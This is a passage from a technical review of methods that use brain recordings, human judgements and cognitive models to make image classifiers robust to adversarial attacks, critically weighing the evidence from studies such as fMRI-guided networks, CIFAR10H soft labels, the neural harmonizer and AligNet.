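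The gains in such work may not come from the brain recordings. Jain and colleagues report that Federer and colleagues (2020) matched a network to recordings from monkey V1 and found better accuracy and more resistance to wrong labels in the training data, but that random numbers with similar statistics brought comparable improvements. Almost any second task can stop a network from fitting its training pictures too closely, and this alone may improve its performance.

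*Monkey upload* matched a small network to V1, V4 and IT, separately and together, and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption. The network classified only about 45% of clean images correctly. Jain and colleagues had expected matching all three areas to work best. With a measure of mismatch based on the strongest correlations between network and brain, matching all three areas did not improve robustness to any corruption, while matching IT alone improved it for two (pixelation and JPEG compression). A second measure pulls the network's and the brain's responses to the same picture together while keeping responses to different pictures varied. With that measure, matching all three areas improved robustness to four corruptions.

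Randomising the neural data made a large difference with the correlation measure, a small one with the measure that helped most, and none with a third. So a noise control in one study cannot show that brain data always or never matter. It is also hard to credit the brain data with much when the choice of measure has such a large effect.

### Seven areas of the human brain

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, ran a more informative test with human data. They reasoned that if the brain builds up robustness in stages, matching a late stage should help a network more than matching an early one. They used functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which track changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. The main analysis used one person's responses to 9,841 photographs.

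Training a classifier takes many more pictures than anyone can view in a scanner, so the researchers used a substitute for the brain:

1. For each of seven brain areas, they trained a ResNet-18 network to predict the area's response to a photograph. They used 8,859 photographs for training and kept 982 for testing.
2. They froze each predictor and ran it on ImageNet photographs that the person had never seen.
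3. They trained another ResNet-18 to sort photographs into 50 ImageNet categories while matching the predicted responses through a neural head. They chose the 50 categories that best resembled what the person had seen.
4. They removed the head and attacked the classifier.

This gave one classifier for each of V1, V2, V4 and four later areas. Four more networks served as controls. One had no neural head, and another was trained to match the output of an untrained predictor with random weights. The last two were trained to match the output of the real V1 and temporal-occipital (TO) predictors for the wrong picture, so their targets looked like brain responses but carried no information about the image being classified.

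Under PGD, the four controls did about equally badly, and all seven guided networks did better. V1 and V2 gave the smallest gains, followed by V4, then three of the later areas, and TO gave the largest. The general order was the same under AutoAttack and three other attacks. It also held on CIFAR-100, but the gains were smaller, perhaps because its images are much smaller than those used to train the predictors.

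The networks ranked in the same order on a different task. Shao and colleagues froze the networks, removed both heads and fed features from the remaining layers to a new network that wrote captions for photographs. When they attacked this system, the captions degraded least with the TO-guided features. At least part of the benefit therefore comes from the features rather than the final step that chooses a category.

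#### What the comparison leaves open

Shao and colleagues reported relative figures, dividing each network's accuracy under attack by its own clean accuracy. A network that falls from 80% to 28% scores 0.35, and one that falls from 70% to 28% scores 0.40, although both get the same number of attacked images right. A loss of clean accuracy could therefore make a network look more robust, and readers cannot tell from these figures whether clean accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. None of the comparison networks had adversarial training, so the study also does not show how much of that method's robustness brain guidance can match.

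TO's top ranking is a little awkward for the theory, because TO responds strongly to motion and researchers seldom study it as an area for recognising objects, though it may help with three-dimensional shape. TO also gave the cleanest recordings. The picture accounted for about 43% of the variation in its responses, compared with 29% to 32% in the other areas. In three more people the exact order varied, but later areas consistently helped more than early ones. Data quality cannot explain the whole pattern, since V1 and V2 did not overtake the later areas even in people with good V1 and V2 recordings.

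The controls rule out some simple explanations, such as the mere presence of a second task, but they do not isolate the brain's contribution. The TO predictor is a neural network that has learned something about the content of thousands of photographs, whereas the control networks received either the output of random weights or information about the wrong picture. A predictor trained on captions or on people's descriptions would also supply meaningful information about the right picture. Without such a control, it is unclear whether the classifier benefits from a brain-like representation in particular or would benefit from any rich description of the image.

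Shao and colleagues compared the guided networks with five networks trained with different strengths of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Both weight decay and brain guidance made a network's loss change more gradually as the image changed. But the guided networks were better at resisting adversarial examples made for the unguided network, even when the loss was about equally smooth. They also relied more on shape, and were more likely to classify a llama with the texture of broccoli as a llama, as a person would. So brain guidance has effects beyond this kind of smoothing, though guidance from a non-biological source could too.

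### Smaller gains from EEG

*Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (Guo, Choksi and colleagues, 2024) used electroencephalography (EEG), which is much cheaper than MRI or surgery on monkeys. EEG records voltages at the scalp many times a second but gives little information about exactly where in the brain they arise. Ten people viewed 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object. A ResNet-50 learned to name the object in each photograph and to predict the voltages at 17 electrodes over the back of the head, at 100 moments from shortly before the picture appeared to 0.8 seconds afterwards.

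Instead of choosing α by hand, the researchers let training set the balance:

$$L = \frac{1}{2\delta_1^2}L_{\text{EEG}} + \frac{1}{2\delta_2^2}L_{\text{class}} + \log\delta_1 + \log\delta_2$$

The network learns δ₁ and δ₂ along with its weights. Raising δ₁ makes EEG errors count for less in the loss, but it also increases the term log δ₁, which keeps δ₁ from growing without limit.

The researchers tried 24 designs, which differed in the layers they used and in how they turned those layers into a predicted EEG. They trained each design from three starting points for each of the ten people. All 24 designs were more robust on average than a ResNet-50 trained only to classify. The average gain ranged from 1.9 to 8.0 percentage points under ℓ2 PGD, and from 1.1 to 4.4 under ℓ∞ PGD.

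These averages cover mostly weak attacks. Seven of the ten ℓ∞ budgets were about a quarter of a brightness level or less. The largest ℓ2 budget, 1.0, alters each value by only about two-thirds of a level when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image with values from 0 to 1, though Guo and colleagues describe it as high. They report gains relative to the ordinary network rather than clean accuracy itself, and they did not test an adversarially trained network. They acknowledge that their results fall short of the best defences.

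Here too, control networks trained on shuffled EEG or random numbers became more robust, although real EEG helped most in the best design. Guo and colleagues conclude that the statistics of the signal must account for some of the benefit.

Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61 for the voltages recorded 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared. These correlations are suggestive, but the choice of layers could explain part of them, because designs that combined the last two blocks of the ResNet often did well on both measures. Another result loosely agrees with the fMRI study. The network predicted the electrodes over the early visual areas best, but its robustness was more closely related to how well it predicted electrodes slightly further forward, which pick up later stages of processing.

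### Does guidance work by changing which details matter?

Even if brain data help, the studies so far have not shown how. One proposal is that they train the network to ignore fine detail. This would fit the results from mice, whose vision is blurry. If it is correct, blurring the training pictures might have the same effect without any recordings.

Researchers describe detail in terms of spatial frequency. One can write any image as a sum of striped patterns, each with a frequency in cycles per image, the number of light-dark pairs that fit across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, patterns below 3.5 cycles have pairs more than 64 pixels wide and carry the rough layout of the scene. At 56 to 112 cycles, each pair is only two to four pixels wide, the scale of fine texture.

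Subramanian and colleagues (2023) had proposed a different candidate, a narrow middle band of frequencies from 28 to 56 cycles per image. They found that people rely heavily on this "human channel". Noise within it badly impaired recognition, while noise at other frequencies had little effect. Networks that relied more on the same band also tended to be more robust.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested both ideas. They used attacks to find out which frequencies the seven networks guided by fMRI and the four controls relied on. PGD can change an image only by a limited amount, so its changes should be concentrated in the details to which the network is most sensitive. The researchers attacked each network at 4/255, kept the changes that succeeded, and measured how much of the changes' energy fell into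 each frequency band. They then compared each network's shift from the unguided network with its gain in robustness, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if they are reversed.

| Frequency band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness gain (ρ) |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 (human channel) | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlation for the human channel is almost perfect. Robustness here was the area under the curve of accuracy against budget. It was not divided by clean accuracy, a step that made the 2024 results harder to interpret, and later brain areas still tended to give larger gains. But the correlation covers only ten networks, and the brain area used for guidance could have affected robustness and frequency separately. Testing whether the frequency shift causes the robustness requires producing the shift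 on its own.

#### Steering the networks

The researchers did this by altering some of the training pictures. Each striped pattern in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Randomising the phases keeps all the patterns at their original strength but moves them out of line, so that the objects dissolve. Shao and colleagues randomised the phases only outside the band they wanted the network to use. If φ is the original phase at some frequency and φ_r is a random one, the new phase is

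$$\phi' = \arg\!\big(M e^{i\phi} + (1-M)\, e^{i\phi_r}\big)$$

where arg takes the angle of the result. The mask M is 1 at frequencies to keep, 0 at those to scramble completely, and in between at the edges of the band. Because the scrambled frequencies are still present but no longer tell the network anything useful about the object, it has good reason to rely on the others.

The researchers trained networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet categories, replacing either 30% or 50% of the training pictures with scrambled ones. For one set of networks, the scrambled pictures kept only the human channel intact. For another, they kept only frequencies below 3.5 cycles. Two more sets used wider low-frequency masks, based on earlier work with blur, that let through part of the human channel. The researchers tested five networks per condition on ordinary pictures, using PGD attacks with budgets from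 1/255 to 7/255.

Steering the networks towards the human channel made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. The steering did work, since the attacks put more of their energy into that band. Networks trained on a mixture of the two kinds of picture were also less robust than ordinary ones. This is evidence against the possibility that the human channel helps only in combination with low frequencies, as it might in the guided networks, which relied more on both. In a further test, scrambling only the human channel reduced robustness, but scrambling the lowest frequencies reduced it more.

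Low-frequency steering did somewhat better, making networks as robust as ordinary ones or slightly more so. For a fair comparison with brain guidance, Shao and colleagues trained two more sets of low-frequency networks, matching the guided networks' training as closely as possible. One set shifted towards low frequencies about twice as much as the guided networks did, yet was no more robust than any of them. The other shifted up to four times as much and only matched the network guided by the lateral-occipital area, which had barely shifted. If low frequencies were the main cause of the guided networks' robustness, the much larger shift should have brought at least as much robustness. Low frequencies may therefore explain a small part of the benefit of brain guidance, while the human channel on its own seems to explain none of it.

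The steering experiments are also limited because they used training pictures to change the frequency preferences of a whole network, whereas neurons within a single brain area prefer many different frequencies, partly because of how they are wired. Shao and colleagues accept that building such preferences into the network might give a different result. They point to earlier work in which a fixed filter that removed high frequencies did improve robustness, although such a filter also changes the gradients that an attacker uses. The experiments still count strongly against the simple version of the idea, that relying on the same frequency band as people makes a network robust.

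### A geometric explanation

Steering also failed to make the networks much more brain-like. Shao and colleagues measured how similar each network's responses to 1,000 pictures were to one another, and compared these similarities with those in V1, V4 and TO. Most of the steered networks were about as close to the brain as an ordinary network, while the guided ones were closer. They suggest that a network may use the right frequencies without extracting the right information from them. They now favour an explanation based on how the brain arranges its responses to pictures.

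One can treat the response of a brain area or network layer as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron or unit. Pictures of dogs then form a cloud of points, which researchers call a manifold, and pictures of trucks form another. These clouds are tangled together in the raw pixels, but they become more compact and easier to separate with a flat boundary along the ventral stream. On this account, a preference for certain frequencies is a by-product of separating categories. Coarse shape stays fairly stable across views of a dog and fine texture does not, so an area that separates dogs from trucks will tend to rely on shape.

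A 2025 revision of Shao, Ma and colleagues' fMRI paper, retitled *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, provides some direct evidence for this. They measured the clouds and found that they do become smaller and more separable along the human ventral stream. The guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gains in robustness. Training networks to match only the geometry of the clouds was enough to reproduce the pattern of larger gains from later areas, though only qualitatively.

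Well-separated clouds cannot be the whole explanation, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a picture's point lies at a distance m from the nearest boundary, and that changing the picture by an amount ‖δ‖ moves the point by at most K‖δ‖. The answer is then safe against every change with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{K}$$

Compact, well-separated clouds make m larger, but they do not guarantee the small K that a robust network also needs. Ordinary networks separate clean pictures of dogs and trucks very well, yet they fail under attack because their K is so large that an invisible change to the picture moves the point a long way. The smoother loss that Shao and colleagues found in their guided networks suggests that guidance also helps reduce K.

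The geometric result also weakens the case for using brain recordings. If a few coarse properties of the clouds produce much of the benefit, engineers could try to impose those properties directly, using category labels instead of recordings.

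## Human judgements, memory and cognitive biases used in training

Asking people about pictures is much cheaper than recording from a brain, which takes a scanner, electrodes or monkeys. People can name an object, mark the part of a picture that identifies it, or pick the odd one out of three, and a network can learn from their answers. Other defences borrow a mechanism from cognitive psychology, such as memory for particular objects. Both kinds of defence model how people categorise and remember what they see, rather than how the eye and the early visual cortex process it.

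Designers of these training methods usually claim that the network becomes more robust while keeping or even improving its clean accuracy. The evidence supports the claim about clean accuracy for some of the methods. The evidence for robustness is more limited, because most of the attacks used to test it were weak and the gains in one of the most prominent studies came from tests with no attacker.

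### Labels that record people's doubts

An ordinary training label is one-hot: a list with a 1 for the correct category and a 0 for every other. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) argues that these labels leave out useful information. A blurry photo of a cat can look a bit like a dog, and a network that confuses cats with dogs has probably learned more than a network that confuses cats with trucks.

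CIFAR10H contains 511,400 human judgements covering all 10,000 images in CIFAR-10's test set, or about 51 per image. The 2,571 participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of ten labels arranged around it. The images' low resolution was an advantage, because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs. Even so, most of the disagreement came from about 30% of the images.

Suppose 50 people see a blurry cat, and 40 of them answer "cat", eight "dog" and two "deer". With the categories in the order airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, the two kinds of label are:

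- One-hot label: (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)
- Human soft label: (0, 0, 0, 0.80, 0.04, 0.16, 0, 0, 0, 0)

Training then minimises the cross-entropy between people's answers and the network's:

$$L = -\sum_{c} p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here p_hum is the share of people who chose category c for image x, and p_θ is the probability the network gives c. With a one-hot label, the loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" 100%. With the human label, a network that gives "cat" 98% and splits the rest between "dog" and "deer" has a loss of 0.94, while one whose probabilities match people's answers exactly has a loss of 0.60, the lowest possible.

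Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network with each type of label. Because the human judgements covered CIFAR-10's test set, they trained on 9,000 of those images at a time and tested on the 50,000 training images. Human labels improved every network on every test set. They raised average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.5% to 84.5%, and the gain was larger on less familiar images. The test set least like the training images contained related objects that the networks had never seen, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse", and accuracy there rose from 49.4% to 51.4%.

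These gains are small but consistent. Their size may depend on the shortage of training images, which also explains why clean accuracy was so low for CIFAR-10. In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained the networks on the full 50,000 images, then fine-tuned them with one kind of label or the other. For this experiment, they reported only that human labels did not reduce accuracy.

The second experiment also compared labels based on people's answers to each image with two alternatives. Mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. The other method gave every image in a category the same soft label, the average of people's answers for that category. For the VGG network, the cross-entropy to human answers on new images was 0.54 after fine-tuning with one-hot labels, 0.47 with mixup, 0.42 with category averages and 0.34 with a separate human label for each image. People's uncertainty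 about individual images therefore contains information that the averages lose. But this test measures how closely the network matches people's answers, which training on such answers should improve. On new images with ordinary labels, the human labels had a less consistent advantage, and mixup did better for one network.

### Why a lower loss is not robustness

To test robustness, Peterson and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 4, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The table shows the results of a one-step attack, which uses the whole budget in a single move along the gradient.

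| Network | Accuracy, one-hot labels | Accuracy, human labels | Change in points | Loss, one-hot labels | Loss, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (pre-activation) | 17% | 29% | +12 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Wide ResNet | 24% | 35% | +11 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| ResNet | 15% | 23% | +8 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| DenseNet | 17% | 19% | +2 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| VGG | 7% | 8% | +1 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Shake-Shake | 39% | 39% | 0 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
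| ResNeXt | 25% | 24% | −1 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| PyramidNet | 22% | 19% | −3 | 5.7 | 2.8 |

Accuracy rose in five of the eight networks, and the loss fell in all eight, usually by about half. Under PGD, however, accuracy fell to 0% with one-hot labels and 1% with human labels. The loss still rose more slowly in the networks trained on human labels, and Peterson and colleagues concluded that these networks take much more effort to attack.

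The 1% is the more important result, because the human labels made VGG less sure of its wrong answers but barely reduced their number. The loss in these tests is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct category. VGG's average loss of 7.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.04%, and its loss of 4.1 with human labels to about 1.7%. With ten categories, the one the network chooses must have a probability of at least 10%, so any image with a loss above 2.3 is certain to be misclassified.

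A network's loss can fall without any of its answers changing. If a network with two categories gives the wrong one a score of 10 and the right one a score of 0, its loss is about 10. Dividing both scores by ten leaves the wrong category ahead but cuts the loss to about 1.3. Soft labels have a similar effect, because they train the network to avoid extreme confidence. Peterson and colleagues found that networks trained on human labels were far less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This helps people decide when to trust a classifier, but it does not stop an attacker from changing the classifier's answer.

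### Labels based on cognitive architectures

Labels can also reflect similarities between categories without new human judgements. In *Modifying the one-hot encoding technique can enhance the adversarial robustness*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2024) started from two cognitive architectures. ACT-R describes the mind as a set of modules for functions such as vision, memory and movement, while QN-MHP describes it as a network of processors in which pieces of information queue for attention. Sun and colleagues found nothing in either that supports a one-hot output. They thought CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, was much closer to human visual cognition.

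They therefore propose replacing one-hot labels with an encoding of each category's name in natural language, or with another code that preserves similarities between categories. One-hot labels place every pair of categories the same distance apart, so mistaking a cat for a dog is as serious as mistaking it for a truck. A language-based code places "cat" closer to "dog" than to "truck".

Sun and colleagues report that this can make a network more robust, especially at recognising visual symbols. They support the claim with experiments and an analysis of Lipschitz continuity, which limits how far the output can move when the input changes by a given amount. This limit is the K in m/K, the size of change that a classifier can safely withstand.

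In the same formula, moving "cat" and "dog" closer together reduces m, the distance from a typical cat to the boundary between them. Unless K falls by at least as much, turning a cat into a dog becomes easier, even if turning it into a truck becomes harder. Robust accuracy counts both errors as failures, so a structured code could make the network's mistakes less severe without reducing how often they occur.

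The appeal to cognitive architectures adds little support. Psychologists built ACT-R and QN-MHP mainly to predict how people perform tasks, including how long they take and what mistakes they make. Neither was meant to explain why tiny changes to an image do not fool people. Even if the mind has no one-hot stage, that may have nothing to do with its robustness.

### A memory for particular pictures

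When people recognise a coffee mug, they often also know whether they have seen that particular mug before. Orhan and Lake (2019), in *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition*, pointed out that ordinary networks lack this kind of episodic memory. They added one to a trained ResNet-50 by storing its internal description of each of the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training images, along with the correct label.

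To classify a new image x, the network computes its description φ(x) and compares it with each stored description μ_k. Each memory then votes for its own label, with a weight that depends on the similarity:

$$\sigma_k = \exp\!\big(\theta\, \phi(x)^{\top}\mu_k\big), \qquad p(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k v_k}{\sum_k \sigma_k}$$

Here v_k is the one-hot label of memory k, and θ controls how much more weight the closest memories get. Suppose the new image has a similarity of 0.9 to one stored dog and 0.8 to each of two stored cats. With θ = 10, the dog has 2.7 times the weight of each cat, and "dog" gets 58% of the vote. With θ = 50, the dog has 148 times the weight of each cat, and "dog" gets 99%.

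In some tests, Orhan and Lake combined this memory with a shape bias by using descriptions from a ResNet-50 trained by Geirhos and colleagues. People rely mostly on an object's overall shape, while ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture. Geirhos and colleagues had trained their network partly on pictures repainted in the styles of various artworks, so that texture no longer identified the object.

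Besides white-box attacks, they tested grey-box ones, in which the attacker knows the network but not the stored memories, as could happen if a company keeps its database private. For their black-box test, they made adversarial examples on a different network, a ResNet-18. The attack was 10-step PGD. The figures below are for a budget of 6% of each image's largest pixel value. For an image with a fully bright pixel, that is about 15 brightness levels, nearly four times the usual ImageNet budget.

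| Network | Clean | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 67.8% | – | 0.0% |
| With memory | 64.1% | 55.2% | 17.0% | 0.1% |
| Shape-biased ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 69.9% | – | 0.0% |
| Shape-biased, with memory | 69.5% | 63.2% | 33.6% | 0.1% |

The shape bias slightly improved clean accuracy, but the memory reduced it by 12 points with ordinary descriptions and by 7 with shape-biased ones. Neither helped against an attacker with full knowledge of the system (the white-box setting). Orhan and Lake acknowledge this and doubt that any defence added only after training could succeed in that setting.

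The memory's advantage is in the grey-box column, where Orhan and Lake's summary compares these scores of 17.0% and 33.6% with 0.0% for the networks without memory. All of these networks faced images designed to fool ResNet-50 or its shape-biased version, but the attacker knew everything about the undefended classifiers and only part of the ones with memory. The difference shows the value of keeping the memory secret, and would disappear if the stored descriptions leaked. The attacks also had to produce a specific wrong answer for each image, so the robust accuracies are probably overestimates.

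One version of the memory, which stored the network's final probabilities instead of descriptions from an earlier layer, seemed to resist white-box attacks. But adversarial examples made for the plain ResNet-50 fooled it easily, even though that attack used less knowledge of the defended model. Replacing the probabilities with the raw scores behind them also made white-box attacks much easier. Orhan and Lake correctly attributed the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

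On corrupted images, the shape bias reduced error but the memory did not. The average error, measured relative to an older network, was 76.4 with or without the memory, and the shape bias lowered it to 73.5 in both cases. Shape probably helps because noise and fog damage local texture more than an object's outline. This human-like reliance on shape still left accuracy at 0.0% under white-box attack. Orhan and Lake note that robustness does seem to lead to a shape bias, since adversarially trained networks tend to rely on shape.

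### Overwriting signals with a human bias

*Deep Robust Neural Networks Inspired by Human Cognitive Bias Against Transfer-based Attacks* (Ogasawara, Kubo and Sato, 2023) draws on top-down processing, in which people's expectations and other biases can override signals from their eyes. Some researchers think this is why human vision is both accurate and robust. The network imitates the effect by overwriting some of its own signals according to a human cognitive bias.

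The defence targets transfer-based attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on their own network and submits them to someone else's. Such attacks are a realistic threat to classifiers that companies run as cloud services. Ogasawara and colleagues report that the defence resists these attacks and random noise on two datasets. It also limits, to some extent, the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

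Resistance to transferred attacks is weak evidence of robustness. In Orhan and Lake's black-box test, an ordinary ResNet-50 with no defence kept 67.8% accuracy, compared with 75.8% on clean images, but the white-box attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A network that overwrites its own signals may process images quite differently from the attacker's substitute model, which alone could make transferred examples fail. An attack designed for the full network, including the overwriting step, would be a much better test.

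### Training networks to look where people look

A classifier can label an image correctly using features that people would not use, such as the branches behind a monkey. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, found that this mismatch has grown as ImageNet networks have become more accurate. They designed the neural harmonizer, a training method that rewards a network for using the same parts of an image that people use.

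The human data come from ClickMe, a project in which people marked the parts of objects that matter for recognition. On animals they tended to mark the face, on cars the front and the wheels, and on aircraft the cockpit and the wings. Nearly 200,000 ImageNet images have such maps. The harmonizer compares them with the network's own maps as follows:

1. It computes the gradient of the network's answer with respect to every pixel. A large gradient means that a small change to that pixel would affect the answer strongly.
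2. It shrinks the network's map and the human map to several sizes, so that rough agreement about the region counts as well as exact agreement.
3. It puts both maps on the same scale and sets values below the average to zero, leaving only the more important regions.
4. It adds the distance between the maps to the training loss.

In symbols, leaving out a standard penalty on large weights,

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \big\| z(P_i(g))^{+} - z(P_i(\phi))^{+} \big\|_2$$

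where g is the network's map, φ is now the human map, P_i shrinks a map to size i, z rescales it, the plus sign removes negative values, and λ sets how much the human maps count. Images without a human map contribute only to the classification loss. Fel and colleagues report that the method made networks more human-like and also more accurate.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) then tested harmonised networks under attack. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would alter a network's answer, using three steps of PGD and adjusting the budget up and down. They called the average size of these changes the network's perturbation tolerance. A harmonised ResNet-50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for an adversarially trained one, but its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 14% higher, at 77.2%.

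The harmonizer therefore lost much less accuracy than adversarial training, but also gave less protection. The comparison may favour the harmonizer, because the adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks but tested with an ℓ2 attack. Raising λ, the weight on the human maps, from 1 to 10 also lowered clean accuracy slightly, from 75.9% to 75.4% in ConvNeXt Tiny and from 78.6% to 78.1% in MaxViT Tiny.

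A network can also have a higher average tolerance but lower robust accuracy. Suppose one network tolerates changes of size 1 on three images and 37 on a fourth, while another tolerates changes of size 8 on all four. The first has the higher average, 10 against 8, but at an attack budget of 5 it still classifies only one of the four images correctly, while the second classifies all four correctly. Every attack in the study eventually succeeded, and the published averages do not show how many images would still be classified correctly at a standard budget.

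Three PGD steps are very few, and a longer search might find smaller changes that fool the model. This matters especially here because the harmonizer trains the gradients that PGD follows, which could cause gradient masking. Linsley and colleagues found similar results with ℓ∞ PGD and, in a very small test, with a slower and stronger attack. These results are somewhat reassuring, but a long attack and a gradient-free one would give stronger evidence.

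#### Attacks that change what people look at

Linsley and colleagues argue that where an attack changes an image matters as well as how large the change is. They also measured adversarial alignment, the correlation between the places an attack alters and the places people marked as important. Attacks on harmonised networks had higher alignment than attacks on any of the other networks. In a photograph of a monkey, for example, the attack distorted the face and left the rest almost unchanged. Attacks on other networks, including adversarially trained ones, altered the background at least as much as the object.

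They see this as protection. If an attack must damage the monkey's face, people are more likely to notice it or have trouble recognising the monkey themselves, so the network's mistake becomes more like a human one. Fort later made a similar argument for his multi-resolution classifier.

The result partly follows from the training. The harmonizer makes the gradient large where people look, and PGD makes its largest changes where the gradient is large, so an attack on a harmonised network should concentrate on the face even if the network is no harder to fool. The result does show that the effect carries over to images outside the training set.

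It is less certain that alignment protects a model from attack. A change to the face can still be too faint to see, and the correlation measures where an attack falls, not whether it alters anyone's judgement. To test that, researchers would have to show people the attacked images and ask what they see.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues report that adversarial training and harmonisation both increase tolerance and alignment, shifting attacks towards the features people use, but that only harmonised networks keep their accuracy on clean ImageNet images.

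### Similarity judgements at a large scale

People also know how categories relate to one another. They recognise that a lizard has more in common with a fish than with a leaf, even if the lizard and the leaf are both green. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues found in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025) that image networks capture fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, better than these broad relationships. One standard network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared textures, colours or backgrounds.

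Their method, AligNet, teaches such relationships using odd-one-out judgements. People see three pictures and pick the one that fits least well, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. Since nobody could collect enough of these judgements to retrain a large network, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a teacher network to produce more:

1. They took SigLIP, a large network trained on images and text, and adjusted its descriptions of images with a simple linear transformation. This made its odd-one-out choices, and its uncertainty about them, more like people's.
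2. They ran the adjusted teacher on ImageNet and grouped the images into clusters. They then formed sets of three, with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. For each set, the teacher gave each of the three possible pairs a probability of being the most similar.
4. They fine-tuned other networks, the students, to give the same probabilities, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

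The teacher matched people's choices 61.7% of the time. Guessing would give 33.3%, and the highest achievable score was about 66.7% because people disagree with one another. An earlier version by Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), under the same title, gives 44.2% for the teacher before the adjustment and a total of ten million artificial judgements.

For one set of three images, the student's loss is

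$$L = \sum_{\text{pairs}} p_{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}}{p_{\text{student}}}$$

Suppose the images show a lizard, a fish and a leaf. The teacher gives lizard and fish a probability of 0.7, lizard and leaf 0.2, and fish and leaf 0.1. A student that relies on colour gives the same pairs 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The loss, which would be zero if the probabilities matched, is 0.59. Training lowers it by bringing the student's descriptions of the lizard and the fish closer together and moving the leaf's description away from the lizard's.

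#### What improved

The aligned networks did better on a wide range of ordinary tasks. When they had to learn new categories from a single example of each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. Every type of network also improved on BREEDS, a test that trains a classifier on some kinds of dog, for instance, and tests it on other kinds. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that image networks tend to get wrong, Muttenthaler and colleagues report gains of up to 9.5 percentage points.

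According to the 2024 version, the average gain was 5.6 points on ImageNet-A, 1.8 on corrupted images, and 1.4 on drawings, sculptures and other renditions, though the SigLIP students got slightly worse on corrupted images and renditions. Accuracy also rose by an average of 1.5 points on ImageNet-ReaL, which has ordinary ImageNet pictures with corrected labels. AligNet therefore provides better evidence than most earlier methods that human data can improve accuracy on unaltered images.

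Some of this improvement could come from SigLIP rather than from the human data, since many students were learning from a stronger network trained on far more data. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore also trained students on the judgements of the unadjusted teacher. A ViT-B student trained on ImageNet matched people's odd-one-out choices 34.9% of the time before fine-tuning, 47.5% after learning from the unadjusted teacher and 60.5% after learning from the adjusted one. The human data clearly made this student more human-like, but their contribution to accuracy is less certain. The teacher also improved on BREEDS after fine-tuning on its own human-adjusted judgements, which suggests that the benefit did not come only from copying a better network.

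#### No attacker in the tests

All these gains are on ordinary images or under distribution shift. ImageNet-A consists of difficult photographs of real objects, which nobody altered to fool the network being tested. The test involves no perturbation budget and no search for that network's weak points. The result is easy to misread as evidence of adversarial robustness because the photographs are often called "natural adversarial examples" and Muttenthaler and colleagues present the result as improved robustness.

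Muttenthaler and colleagues also compare AligNet with adversarial training and find the two about equal on average, again using images that no attacker has altered. For ViT-B, accuracy on ImageNet-A was 11.3% with ordinary training, 15.2% with AligNet and 8.8% with adversarial training. The figures for ordinary and adversarial training come from another group's survey, so differences in training may explain part of AligNet's lead. Adversarial training should do best on a test of resistance to attack, so its last place suggests that ImageNet-A does not measure such resistance.

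## Classifying by asking which category would have produced the image

The methods above use human data to change what a network learns, but most of the resulting networks still map an image straight to a category. One theory of perception suggests working in the other direction. In 1867 Hermann von Helmholtz argued that the brain may need to infer the likely causes of its sensory signals. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, point out that this requires a generative model, which is a model of how the world produces those signals. Nobody has settled how far human vision works this way. People recognise objects very quickly, which fits a direct mapping better, and the brain may combine both approaches.

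A generative classifier applies this theory by picking the category under which an image is most probable. It could resist attacks better than an ordinary network, which can rely on any feature that separates the training categories, however faint. A generative model has to account for the whole image, and an invisible change to a photograph of a cat should not make it look much more like a typical photograph of a dog.

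### Bayes' rule with two categories

The probability that an image x and a category y occur together equals p(x | y) p(y), and also p(y | x) p(x). Setting the two equal and dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}$$

Here the likelihood p(x | y) is how probable the image is among images of category y, and p(y) is how common the category is. Because p(x) is the same for every category, the classifier can ignore it when choosing an answer.

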